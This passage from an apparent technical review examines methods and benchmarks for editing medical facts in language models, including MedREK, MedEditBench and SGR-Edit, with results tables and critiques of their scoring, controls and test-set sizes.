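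To measure how common such near-duplicates were, the researchers counted the facts whose stored key in RECIPE had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with at least one other key in the same batch. (The two similar keys in the ROME example had a similarity of 0.8.) The share of such facts grew with batch size and reached 51.09%. At that point, about half the facts had a close neighbour that RECIPE could confuse them with, though this doesn't mean that half the retrievals failed.

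Some of this overlap probably comes from MedCF itself. All its questions about drug interactions use the same template and differ only in the drug's name, whereas questions from real clinicians would vary more.

### How MedREK finds and applies a correction

MedREK stores each correction as a key and a value. It computes the key from the subject and relation, such as "clofedanol" and "drug interaction", and leaves out the object, which is the answer. A user's question doesn't contain the answer, so including it in the key would make the question and key harder to match.

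RoBERTa, a small language model, first turns the text into vectors. MedREK takes the vector that RoBERTa produces for the text as a whole and joins it to the mean, maximum and minimum of the individual token vectors. The result, x, goes through a small network:

z = ReLU(W₂W₁x) + W₁x

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices. MedREK applies the same two matrices to stored keys and incoming questions, which puts both in the same space so that a dot product can compare them. This "shared query-key" encoder is the most important part of the method.

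The value comes from the full triple, including the new answer. A separate network encodes the triple, and a prompt encoder converts the result into three or eight vectors, depending on the test set. The model receives these vectors before the user's question as if they were extra tokens, though they don't correspond to any words. When a system retrieves guidelines instead, the model receives text that a clinician could also read.

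The published formula for MedREK's prompt encoder uses attention, which divides a total weight of 1 among the available keys, but it provides only one key. That key must receive the full weight, so all the prompt vectors for a fact should come out identical. Either the code does something that the formula omits, or MedREK in effect repeats one vector several times.

MedREK must also detect when no stored correction applies. GRACE does this with a radius around each key. MedREK instead learns an extra vector, the prototype, to represent "retrieve nothing". It finds the stored key whose dot product with the question is highest, and uses that key's correction only if the prototype's dot product with the question is lower. Otherwise the model runs as if no edit existed.

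The encoder learns both halves of this decision from a loss with two parts. The first part pulls an edited question and its rewording towards the right fact, and pulls unrelated questions towards the prototype. It also removes the right fact from the candidates and trains the encoder to match the question to the prototype rather than to any remaining fact, which is the behaviour required for the clofedanol question. The second part rewards the target answer when the prompt is present and penalises changes to unrelated answers.

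After 200 epochs of training, MedREK can add a fact to Meditron in 0.012 seconds. MedLaSA, which fine-tunes for 70 epochs per edit, takes 16.8 seconds, and MEMIT takes 18.2.

### What MedVersa repaired

Before testing MedREK, Xia and colleagues had to fix a defect in MedCF. Some of its questions appeared both as an edit to make and as an unrelated answer to preserve, so an editor could pass one test only by failing the other. This probably happened because of how MedCF's developers built the locality tests. A drug has many side effects, and the triples (primaquine, side effect, nausea) and (primaquine, side effect, headache) would both produce the question "What side effect is caused by Primaquine?" The same difficulty with lists made the sacituzumab recommendation hard to edit.

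In a batch, one entry's edit can also conflict with another entry's locality question. Xia and colleagues removed the conflicting entries, including 47 of the 801 in the test set, and called the cleaned version MedCF++.

MedCF++ still covered a narrow range of subjects, since 71.8% of it is pharmacology. The researchers therefore built MedVersa from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from medical entrance exams. A typical entry asks for the treatment of multiple carboxylase deficiency. The correct answer is biotin, and the false target is thiamine, one of the wrong options in the original exam question. MedVersa covers 20 subjects, compared with 12 in MedCF++, and its largest subject, anatomy, makes up only 11.2% of the dataset.

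The repair went too far with pharmacology, which now accounts for just 2.05% of the questions, less than a third of the share for forensic medicine. This makes MedVersa a poor test for anyone who mainly wants to correct drug information.

MedVersa's locality test is also easier. It uses a question about a different fact from the same medical subject. For the carboxylase question, that fact is the age at which infants begin purposeful movement. After a single edit, MEMIT scored 99.4% on this test, but only 77.4% on the MedCF++ questions that test other facts about the same entity. A high locality score on MedVersa is therefore weak evidence that correcting a fact about a drug would leave other facts about that drug unchanged.

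### How well MedREK does

Xia and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 simultaneous edits. The results below are for Meditron, with the four MedCF++ locality scores averaged.

| Test set | Editor | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCF++ | MEMIT | 1 | 79.1 | 69.2 | 91.7 |
| MedCF++ | MEMIT | 100 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 83.9 |
| MedCF++ | RECIPE | 1 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 93.3 |
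| MedCF++ | RECIPE | 100 | 68.3 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| MedCF++ | MedREK | 1 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 99.1 |
| MedCF++ | MedREK | 100 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| MedVersa | MEMIT | 1 | 70.0 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| MedVersa | MEMIT | 100 | 70.3 | 49.2 | 89.7 |
| MedVersa | RECIPE | 1 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 99.0 |
| MedVersa | RECIPE | 100 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 84.2 |
| MedVersa | MedREK | 1 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| MedVersa | MedREK | 100 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 99.5 |

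MedREK's performance hardly deteriorated as the batch of edits grew. On a second model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, its efficacy with 100 edits was 76.4% on MedCF++ and 69.5% on MedVersa, compared with 51.4% and 55.7% for MEMIT. On Meditron, removing MedREK's shared encoder lowered efficacy with 100 MedCF++ edits from 78.0% to 56.7%, while removing the attention-based prompt encoder lowered it only to 73.2%.

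On MedCF++, which repeats its templates, RECIPE's efficacy fell as the batch grew. On MedVersa, where the questions are more varied, efficacy stayed at 57.9%, but locality still dropped by 15 points. So varied wording seems to help an editor find the right correction, but it doesn't stop unrelated questions from triggering a wrong one.

With 100 MedCF++ edits, MedREK retrieved the right correction for 99.74% of the edited questions, compared with about 75% for RECIPE. Yet MedREK's efficacy was only 78.0%, so almost all of the remaining error must arise after retrieval. The model is given the right correction but still doesn't fully reproduce the answer, which better matching can't fix. MedREK also retrieved a correction for 5 to 7% of the unrelated questions in the three locality tests with a breakdown of its behaviour, although this often left the answer unchanged.

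MedLaSA was tested only on single edits, because its scales belong to individual edits. On MedVersa, its efficacy of 74.3% nearly matched MedREK's and its paraphrase generality of 71.6% was slightly higher, but its locality was 87.0%. On MedCF++, its average locality was 81.2%, compared with 95.1% in the original MedCF results. Xia and colleagues present this drop as evidence that changing parameters harms unrelated knowledge. Deleting 47 entries during cleaning can't have caused the drop, because even if they had all scored 100%, the average would have fallen only to 94.8%. The rerun must have differed from the original in some other way, perhaps in how it handled the scales, so the size of MedREK's lead over MedLaSA is uncertain.

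A batch of 100 is also small, because Guan and colleagues found enough revised guidance to write 721 questions, and a maintained medical model would accumulate more corrections every year.

Little in either editor is specific to medicine apart from the training examples. Neither uses a drug classification, a date or a patient group. General-purpose editors may do just as well. Results from Ma and colleagues, whose team includes MedLaSA's first author, offer some support for this. Their editor, StableEdit, rescales each new update using running statistics from earlier ones, so that successive edits interfere less. Without any medical tuning, it had higher efficacy, generality and locality on MedCF than its general-purpose predecessor, UltraEdit, in both models they report.

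### From false targets to real errors

All of these results come from counterfactual edits. As with CounterFact, the targets are false, so a new answer clearly came from the edit. A high score shows that an editor can force an arbitrary answer into a model, which is necessary for correcting errors.

It is much weaker evidence that the editor can correct a model's real mistakes. An edit from "nausea" to "stinging" replaces a true answer, which the model may or may not have given before the edit. MedCF and MedVersa don't restrict their edits to questions that the model got wrong. In a real correction, the model starts with an error. The model may give that wrong answer with high confidence because its training text repeated an old guideline for years, or the answer may be little more than a guess.

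The resulting bias could go in either direction. A true correction could be easier than a false one, because other facts the model has learned may support it. If it has learned that biotin is a cofactor for carboxylases, that should help an edit towards "biotin" and hinder one towards "thiamine". But for a superseded treatment, the related facts are probably just as outdated as the answer and would favour the old drug. Random targets such as "stinging" also don't test the fine distinctions that matter in practice, such as those between two similar drugs or two stages of a cancer. MedVersa's exam distractors are closer to real confusions.

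Results on genuine errors suggest that the false-target scores are too optimistic. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also drew on MedMCQA, but kept only questions that the model had answered incorrectly and used the correct answer as the target. MEMIT's efficacy on these was between 25.0% and 47.0% across three models, compared with 70.0% for single edits on MedVersa. The models and the scoring differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the kind of target. A cleaner test would edit the same model on the same questions, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

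Huang and colleagues build training data that more closely resembles real correction. After a model rejects a current cancer recommendation, they ask it to give its own alternative and explain how the two differ clinically. The update then contrasts the current recommendation with the answer the model would have given, instead of with a random entity. Their method is further training rather than a single-fact edit, but an editing benchmark could choose its targets the same way.

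## How often does an edit correct a medical answer the model had wrong?

In MedEditBench, the strictest published test, edits usually correct fewer than half of the model's wrong answers. Chen and colleagues presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. Unlike in MedCF, the edits target real errors, as a developer's would. The questions are multiple choice, so some apparent corrections may be lucky guesses.

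### How MedEditBench selects its questions

The questions come from MedMCQA, the exam collection behind MedVersa, and from MedExQA, a similar one. Both include an explanation or textbook reference for each answer. For each model, Chen and colleagues kept only the questions it got wrong without the reference but right with the reference in its prompt. The second condition excluded questions that had poor references or were too hard for the model even with help. One of the questions kept for LLaMA-8B was which material dentists use in its pure form. The model had chosen amalgam, but the correct answer is gold.

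The benchmark adds new clinical scenarios that depend on the same facts, and keeps only those the model also gets wrong. It also adds off-topic questions that the model gets right. Before any edit, the model therefore scores 0% on the original questions and the new scenarios, and 100% on the off-topic questions. Accuracy on these three sets after an edit measures efficacy, transfer and locality, respectively. No set contains reworded versions of the original questions, so the benchmark doesn't measure paraphrase generality.

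The target of each edit is the text of the correct option, without its letter. After the edit, the researchers shuffle the options of the original question so that the model can't pass by memorising a letter. The model must then write a rationale before choosing an answer.

### Single-edit results

Chen and colleagues tested five familiar editors and AnyEdit, which splits a long target into chunks and edits them in one after another. These are the efficacy scores (%) for single edits:

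| Editor | LLaMA-8B, MedExQA | LLaMA-8B, MedMCQA | LLaMA-3B, MedExQA | LLaMA-3B, MedMCQA | Qwen-7B, MedExQA | Qwen-7B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.5 | 46.6 | 36.7 | 14.4 | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| ROME | 37.0 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| MEMIT | 39.1 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| GRACE | 34.8 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 23.0 |
| AnyEdit | 34.8 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 26.0 |
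| AlphaEdit | 47.8 | 43.9 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 51.0 |

Only three of the 36 scores are above 50%, all on Qwen-7B: 66.0% for LoRA, and 60.0% and 51.0% for AlphaEdit. At the low end, LoRA corrected only 14.4% of LLaMA-3B's MedMCQA errors, fewer than random guessing would.

The next table gives transfer and locality (%) on the MedMCQA questions.

| Editor | Transfer, LLaMA-8B | Transfer, LLaMA-3B | Transfer, Qwen-7B | Locality, LLaMA-8B | Locality, LLaMA-3B | Locality, Qwen-7B |
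|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 41.6 | 33.7 | 36.0 | 70.8 | 52.9 | 77.0 |
| ROME | 29.6 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 64.8 | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| GRACE | 29.2 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 80.7 | 93.0 | 69.0 |
| AnyEdit | 25.5 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 31.2 | 27.8 | 42.0 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 64.0 |

AlphaEdit had the best average over the three measures on LLaMA-8B. On the MedMCQA questions, it corrected 43.9% of the errors it was used to edit and 31.2% of the errors on new scenarios, and the model kept 86.7% of its previously correct answers.

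Chen and colleagues contrast these results with the efficacy of over 90% reported on general benchmarks, and conclude that no existing method is effective enough for medicine. But part of the difference is due to scoring. CounterFact, a general benchmark, is scored more loosely than MedEditBench, which requires the model to reason its way to the correct option.

That requirement has a large effect. When the researchers asked LLaMA-8B for the answer alone, AlphaEdit's efficacy on MedMCQA rose from 43.9% to 62.3%, ROME's from 32.7% to 52.8% and MEMIT's from 28.3% to 44.0%, while LoRA's fell from 46.6% to 29.6%. Changing the answer format can move efficacy by 15 to 20 points, more than the gap between most of the editors. Using a rationale as the edit's target, as the researchers' own method SGR-Edit does, also generally raises efficacy.

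Newer editors might do better. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) tests three of them on a medical benchmark of 930 edits, which may be a version of MedEditBench. It reports that its own method inserts the medical facts effectively, but it measures only efficacy and general ability, not success on new clinical scenarios.

### How much of this is chance?

Most of the questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Guessing can therefore affect which questions the benchmark selects. Because the model may be guessing, a single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show whether it has a false belief.

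Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the rest, getting 125 of those right by luck. Its total is 625 right and 375 wrong. If it answers all the questions again without any edit, and guesses afresh, it will get about 25% of the 375 right. Of the 625, it will still get the 500 it knows and about 31 of the 125 lucky guesses, or 85% in total. An editor that did nothing would therefore score 25% for efficacy, 25% for transfer (if the same holds for the scenarios) and 85% for locality. AnyEdit's actual scores on LLaMA-8B were 36.6%, 25.5% and 78.9%.

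This calculation overstates the problem if nothing else changes between the two tests. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable next token, so the same prompt would produce the same answer. But they shuffled the options of the original questions, which could change an uncertain answer. The edit also changes the model slightly, which can change the answer to any question where the model's decision was close. This is especially likely when the model writes a long rationale first, because one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

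An edit could also stop the model from giving its old wrong answer without teaching it the right one. If the model then picked randomly among the other three options, it would be right a third of the time. Only four of the 18 transfer scores on MedMCQA are higher than that, and three of those are LoRA's.

Chen and colleagues do not report retesting the unedited model under the same conditions, which is the obvious control. Their "pre-edit" scores are 0% and 100% because of how they selected the questions.

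GRACE may have provided a control by accident. On Qwen-7B, it scored exactly 23.0%, 32.0% and 69.0% on MedMCQA whether its target was a plain answer, a textbook passage or a rationale. The researchers suspect that new inputs rarely fell within the radius around a stored key. If so, GRACE left the model essentially unedited, and these are the scores of unedited Qwen-7B under the test conditions. (The same comparison isn't possible on the LLaMA models, because the paper's full results list identical figures for GRACE and AnyEdit there, apparently by mistake.)

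Compared with that baseline, AlphaEdit gained 28 points in efficacy and 10 in transfer, but lost 5 in locality. MEMIT gained 24 points in efficacy but lost 2 in transfer. LoRA's locality of 77.0% is 8 points better than the baseline, although it looks like damage to nearly a quarter of the model's correct answers. With about 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so only the gains in efficacy are clearly real.

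GRACE shows a different pattern on LLaMA-3B, scoring 26.7% for efficacy, 7.0% for transfer and 93.0% for locality. These scores would be expected if GRACE rarely activated and most of the changes came from shuffling the options. Chance therefore seems to affect the new scenarios much less for this model. The other editors scored between 23.0% and 33.7% on those scenarios, so they must have changed many of the model's answers, but a model that had lost its old answers and was guessing would score about the same.

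Other results suggest that transfer was weak. In 12 of the 36 combinations of editor, model and question set, the edited model did better on the new scenarios than on the question used for the edit. That would be odd if the edited fact explained its success on the scenarios, although some scenarios may be easier. When LLaMA-8B gave only its answer, transfer was between 21.4% and 25.2% for all four editors tested, which is no better than guessing.

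The locality losses are doubtful for a similar reason. AlphaEdit's locality on LLaMA-3B was 77.5% after a single edit, yet 20 successive edits lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.3 points. MMLU includes questions the model originally got wrong as well as ones it got right, so random changes to its answers can cancel out, whereas every change counts as a loss on a set of only correct answers.

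The best editors correct some real errors. The raw scores suggest they correct 40 to 50%, but the gain over making no edit is probably 20 to 30 percentage points. The results don't establish that an edit whose target is a plain answer helps on new patient scenarios.

Researchers could add better controls with little extra work. They could keep only questions that the model gets wrong in every order of the options, then retest the unedited model on them. They could also make a sham edit, on an unrelated fact, to measure how many answers change merely because the weights changed.

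### Small test sets

Chen and colleagues don't state the full sizes of their test sets, but we can estimate them from other figures in the paper. In a separate check of the rationales, they list 46 MedExQA questions for LLaMA-8B, 60 for LLaMA-3B and 50 for Qwen-7B. For MedMCQA, the reported percentages fit roughly 160 to 170 questions for LLaMA-8B, nearly 190 for LLaMA-3B and 100 for Qwen-7B. The sizes differ because each model made different mistakes.

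LoRA corrected LLaMA-8B's answers to 20 of the 46 questions, an efficacy of 43.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The difference between LoRA and AlphaEdit on that set is two corrected answers.

The editors may also not have been tested on the same questions in the Qwen-7B results on MedExQA, which include the two highest efficacy scores in the study. LoRA's percentages fit a set of 50 questions, those of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and AnyEdit fit 46 but not 50, and AlphaEdit's fit 30 or 60. Since the LLaMA-8B set also has 46 questions, some of the Qwen-7B tests might have used questions selected for LLaMA-8B, which Qwen-7B may already have answered correctly before the edit.

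### Rare facts and common ones

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found that ROME's efficacy on medical facts was at least 98%, so medical subject matter alone doesn't make edits fail. They tested the edited model on the exact prompt used for the edit and didn't require a rationale. As with MedCF, the test wasn't limited to facts the model had wrong.

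They mainly asked whether rare facts are harder to edit. They took triples from SNOMED CT, a large graph of clinical terms, and counted the PubMed abstracts that mentioned both the subject and the object of each triple. They called a fact long-tail if fewer than 10 abstracts did. Their dataset, CliKT, contains about 102,000 triples covering 21 relations. Of the 28,375 triples in its test set, 22,952 are long-tail and 210 appear in 1,000 or more abstracts.

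The researchers tried five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND, fine-tuning of a single layer, and IKE, which puts the correction and some worked examples in the prompt. They tested six models, including BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on PubMed. Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy on long-tail facts was 22.9% lower, in relative terms, than on the most common ones. ROME improved accuracy on both, but it was still 16.2% lower on long-tail facts, again in relative terms. For example, if the edited model got 70% of the common facts right, it would get about 59% of the long-tail ones right.

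Rarity had little effect on whether an edit worked on its own prompt. It mattered more when the wording changed:

| Editor | Efficacy, rare facts | Efficacy, common facts | Paraphrase generality, rare facts | Paraphrase generality, common facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 98.7 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| MEMIT | 86.2 | 89.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| MEND | 91.3 | 91.0 | 46.8 | 49.9 |
| IKE | 83.9 | 85.9 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
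| Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 34.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

(Rare facts here appear in fewer than 10 abstracts and common facts in at least 1,000.)

The gaps in paraphrase generality are only 3 to 5 points, and the group of common facts is small. But ROME's score rises steadily through the two groups in between, which contain thousands of facts, so the trend is probably real. ROME's paraphrase generality is also about 30 points lower than its efficacy for rare and common facts alike, which is a much bigger problem.

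Some of that drop may come from the templates. For instance, the prompt "The causative agent of [subject] is" becomes "Which pathogen causes [subject]?", which is the wrong question if the cause is a chemical.

### When several answers are correct

Yi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with rare facts to one-to-many relations, in which the same subject and relation have several correct objects. Such relations account for 90.4% of the long-tail facts. Before editing, BioGPT, another biomedical model, was more than twice as accurate on facts with a single correct object than on facts with several, and rarity made almost no difference to its accuracy on single-object facts. On BioMedLM's long-tail facts, ROME reduced the advantage of single-object facts from 42.2% to 16.4%.

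Propranolol, a heart drug, shows why such relations are hard both to edit and to score. Doctors use it for high blood pressure, angina, the prevention of migraine and essential tremor, among other conditions. Taking just these four gives four triples:

- (propranolol, treats, high blood pressure)
- (propranolol, treats, angina)
- (propranolol, treats, migraine)
- (propranolol, treats, essential tremor)

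All four triples produce the same question, "What does propranolol treat?", but for each triple only its own object counts as correct. An unedited model that always answers "high blood pressure" therefore scores 25%, even though its answer is true every time.

This scoring can also make rare facts look harder than they are. If far more papers mention propranolol with high blood pressure than with tremor, the model will tend to name high blood pressure. The test then records a success on the common fact and a failure on the rare one, even if the model would answer correctly if asked directly whether propranolol treats tremor. This could explain some of the gap Yi and colleagues found between rare and common facts.

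Suppose the model really doesn't know about tremor, and a developer uses ROME to add the missing knowledge. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and assume that the edit raises "essential tremor" to 95% and keeps the probabilities of the other answers in the same proportions.

| Answer to "What does propranolol treat?" | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 60% | 3.0% |
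| Angina | 20% | 1.0% |
| Migraine | 12% | 0.6% |
| Essential tremor | 1% | 95% |
| Anything else | 7% | 0.4% |

The edit has succeeded by the usual measure, but the model now omits three uses instead of one. A pharmacist who asked it about a prescription for a patient with high blood pressure might conclude that the doctor had made a mistake.

Adding the other uses one at a time wouldn't help, because all four edits share a subject and therefore a ROME key. After the tremor edit, the matrix returns the value v₁ for that key. It can return only one value per key, so a later migraine edit replaces v₁ with a new value, v₂, and the tremor edit is lost at that layer unless the search for v₂ happens to preserve it. If each edit were tested immediately after it was made, all four could pass, for an efficacy of 100%, even if only the last one still held at the end.

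Reversing the triple leaves a similar problem, because an edit that makes "propranolol" the answer to "What treats essential tremor?" could make the model less likely to mention primidone, another standard drug for the condition.

A developer could instead use the full list of four uses as the edit's target. The test should then ask for the full list, count missing and wrong items, and include a separate question about each use, because a model might output the list but still answer that propranolol doesn't prevent migraine. MedEditBench largely avoids this difficulty because each question has a fixed set of options with one correct answer, so one-to-many relations are unlikely to explain its low efficacy scores.

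## Do corrected facts reach the model's explanations and reasoning?

An edited model may give the corrected answer when asked, but it may not be able to explain why that answer is right or use the corrected fact when it works through a problem.

Editing a model's answer can leave its reasoning uncorrected. On a MedEditBench question about which material dentists use in its pure form, LLaMA-8B had chosen amalgam instead of gold. Chen and colleagues used MEMIT to edit in the answer "gold" and then asked the model to reason before choosing. It repeated its old reasons for amalgam, contradicted itself, and reverted to amalgam.

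This probably happens because an answer edit raises the probability of "gold" directly after the question. If the model first writes a paragraph about dental materials, it uses facts that the edit didn't change, and that paragraph then influences its final choice. The opposite failure is also possible, where a model writes a correct explanation that has no effect on its answer.

### MedFE: the explanation as the target

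MedFE (Medical Fact Explanation), the companion to MedCF, tests whether an editing method can insert a whole explanation into a model. *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* built its prompts by joining questions from MedMCQA to their correct answers. One prompt reads "In obesity which of the following hormone levels is decreased? Adiponectin." The target is the expert's explanation from MedMCQA, which here describes adiponectin as a protein from fat tissue that makes the body more sensitive to insulin. ChatGPT reworded all 4,225 prompts, and the researchers checked that the meaning had not changed. The test set contains 841 of the prompts.

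These are the results for single edits, with locality averaged over questions on the same topic and questions with similar wording:

| Editor | Efficacy, ChatDoctor | Paraphrase generality, ChatDoctor | Locality, ChatDoctor | Efficacy, Meditron | Paraphrase generality, Meditron | Locality, Meditron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.4 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 66.3 |
| MEND | 40.7 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
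| ROME | 84.0 | 69.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 91.1 |
| MEMIT | 84.6 | 70.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 70.8 | 88.7 |
| LoRA | 94.5 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 81.4 |
| MedLaSA | 98.1 | 93.6 | 86.7 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 84.5 |

MEMIT made more successful edits than MedLaSA on the short answers of MedCF, but MedLaSA made more on explanations. ROME and MEMIT tie a subject to an object, which works better when the object is a drug name than when it is a paragraph. Their scores also drop by about 15 points when the prompt is reworded.

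As on MedCF, the scores are the percentage of tokens the model matched. EasyEdit, the toolkit the researchers used, normally computes them by teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct text up to each point and checks only its next token. The model therefore never has to write the explanation unaided, and many of the tokens are easy to predict. MEND failed at most edits on MedCF but still matched 34% to 41% of the tokens in the explanations.

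The prompt also contains the answer, so MedFE doesn't test whether the model would have chosen adiponectin by itself. It doesn't include a new problem that depends on the explanation either. At most, it measures the second of the three abilities, reproducing an explanation.

### SGR-Edit: a rationale as the target

Chen and colleagues wanted the explanation to change the answer as well. Their method, Self-Generated Rationale Editing (SGR-Edit), gives the unedited model a question, the correct answer and a reference text. The model writes a step-by-step rationale that leads from the reference to the answer, and an ordinary editor such as ROME or LoRA then uses this rationale as its target. The idea comes from belief revision, a field of logic and philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its mind. Some researchers in that field argue that an agent needs an explanation before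 it accepts new information.

The researchers compared this target with the answer alone and with the reference text. For a question about which stain identifies granular corneal dystrophy, an inherited eye disease, the three targets look like this:

| Target | What the editor inserts |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Masson trichrome" |
| Reference | Page references to three textbooks, then facts about the disease: its inheritance, its onset in the first decade of life, the crumb-like deposits in the cornea, and their bright red colour under Masson trichrome |
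| Rationale | Masson trichrome is the stain for this disease; the deposits turn bright red with it; each of the other stains in the question has a different use |

Chen and colleagues checked 456 rationales because any error in them would become part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, compared each rationale with its reference, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged unsupported claims. Average scores for the six groups of rationales ranged from 4.90 to 5.00, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged six rationales. Three people then reviewed a subset, though the paper doesn't report whether they were clinicians.

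This checks whether the rationale is faithful to the reference, so a rationale based on an outdated textbook would pass. The judge may also have been lenient. In the corneal example, the rationale makes claims about other stains that don't appear in the printed reference, and the judge was instructed to look for such claims.

### How much the rationales helped

SGR-Edit raised the average score by 7.7 percentage points on LLaMA-8B, 11.3 on LLaMA-3B and 6.3 on Qwen-7B, compared with editing in the answer alone. The score is the mean of efficacy, transfer and locality, averaged over six editors. The two LLaMA averages in effect count AnyEdit twice, because the GRACE figures duplicate AnyEdit's.

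Leaving GRACE out and separating the three measures gives a clearer picture. These are averages (%) over the other five editors on the MedMCQA questions:

| Model | Measure | Answer | Reference | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | Efficacy | 37.6 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA-8B | Transfer | 30.6 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-8B | Locality | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA-3B | Efficacy | 24.1 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
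| LLaMA-3B | Transfer | 26.5 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA-3B | Locality | 62.6 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen-7B | Efficacy | 43.6 | 46.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen-7B | Transfer | 30.9 | 37.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen-7B | Locality | 67.4 | 73.0 | 75.6 |

At least 60% of the overall gain on each model comes from replacing a bare answer with the reference text. Turning that text into a rationale adds another 2.5 to 5 points, mostly in efficacy. On new clinical scenarios, the rationale adds about 3.5 points for the LLaMA models and subtracts about 3 for Qwen-7B, which is within the margin of error for sets of this size.

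Efficacy may have gained more because a rationale explains why the other options are wrong, which helps when the researchers repeat the original question with the same options but not when they present a new scenario.

The edited model doesn't seem to have to write the rationale itself. On samples of 100 questions, rationales written by DeepSeek-V3 gave a higher average score than self-written ones in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues still prefer self-written rationales because a hospital could then edit its model without sending sensitive data to an outside system.

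There is better evidence that rationales affect reasoning in a comparison of two ways of asking the original question. LLaMA-8B either answered at once or reasoned first, and its efficacy (%) was as follows:

| Editor | Answer target, answers at once | Answer target, reasons first | Rationale target, answers at once | Rationale target, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.8 | 32.7 | 64.2 | 52.8 |
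| MEMIT | 44.0 | 28.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 43.9 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| LoRA | 29.6 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 66.5 |

When the edit's target was a rationale, having the model reason before answering lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit by 5 to 11 points, compared with 16 to 20 points when the target was an answer. A correction is therefore more likely to survive the model's reasoning if the edit included reasons, although it is still somewhat fragile. LoRA is an exception, since reasoning first raised its scores with both targets.

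After rationale edits, the model scored 23% to 30% on new scenarios when it answered immediately, roughly the level of guessing, and 36% to 50% when it reasoned first. This difference would be expected if the corrected fact influenced the answer through the written reasoning. But reasoning alone might have corrected some answers, and the unedited model was not retested to show how many.

### Scoring the explanations

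Chen and colleagues also scored the rationales that the edited models wrote. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a target text, from 0 to 1. On LLaMA-8B, the average of the two was much higher after rationale edits than after reference edits:

| Editor | Reference target | Rationale target |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.098 | 0.241 |
| MEMIT | 0.095 | 0.271 |
| LoRA | 0.137 | 0.443 |

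The two columns aren't comparable, because the researchers scored each model against the text they had edited into it. After a rationale edit, they compared the model's new step-by-step rationale with one it had written earlier. After a reference edit, they compared the model's rationale with a textbook excerpt that could include page numbers and abbreviations. The rationale edits would probably have scored higher even if both models had learned the fact equally well.

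Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy because one wrong word barely lowers the score, as in MolEdit's toxicity descriptions.

The third measure, Quality of Reasoning, avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-V3 graded each explanation on whether it reached the right answer, whether its medical facts were accurate, and whether it was logical, relevant and complete. Rationale edits generally scored higher than reference edits here too. But DeepSeek-V3 had the correct answer and gave credit for reaching it, so methods with higher efficacy would tend to score higher on reasoning as well.

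Even a perfect grade would not show that the explanation caused the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could delete the step about gold resisting corrosion, or replace it with a false one, and check whether the model still chose gold.

*ACE* (2025) reports a test of this kind for general knowledge, but it interferes with the model's internal states instead of its written text. Its editor changes how the model finds an intermediate subject, such as a sport, as well as the final answer. When the researchers masked the part of the edit that supplied the final answer, the internal signal for that answer fell by over 40%, while the signal for the intermediate step, "basketball", remained. The model was therefore using the new fact in its intermediate steps, not just in its final answer. None of the medical editing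 studies reports a comparable test.

### Does reasoning bring the old belief back?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can, but all use general knowledge. The closest to the amalgam case is *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), which edited models trained to reason at length before they answer. The edits produced the right next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned to the outdated fact. In other cases, the model kept its reasoning consistent by inventing a plausible explanation, which may be harder for a clinician to catch than an obvious contradiction.

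In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a reasoning model that also reads images. They counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the edited fact. Depending on the editor and the test, this score was between 5.5 and 99 points lower than the score from teacher-forced token matching. Fine-tuning and LoRA destroyed the model's reasoning format in every output.

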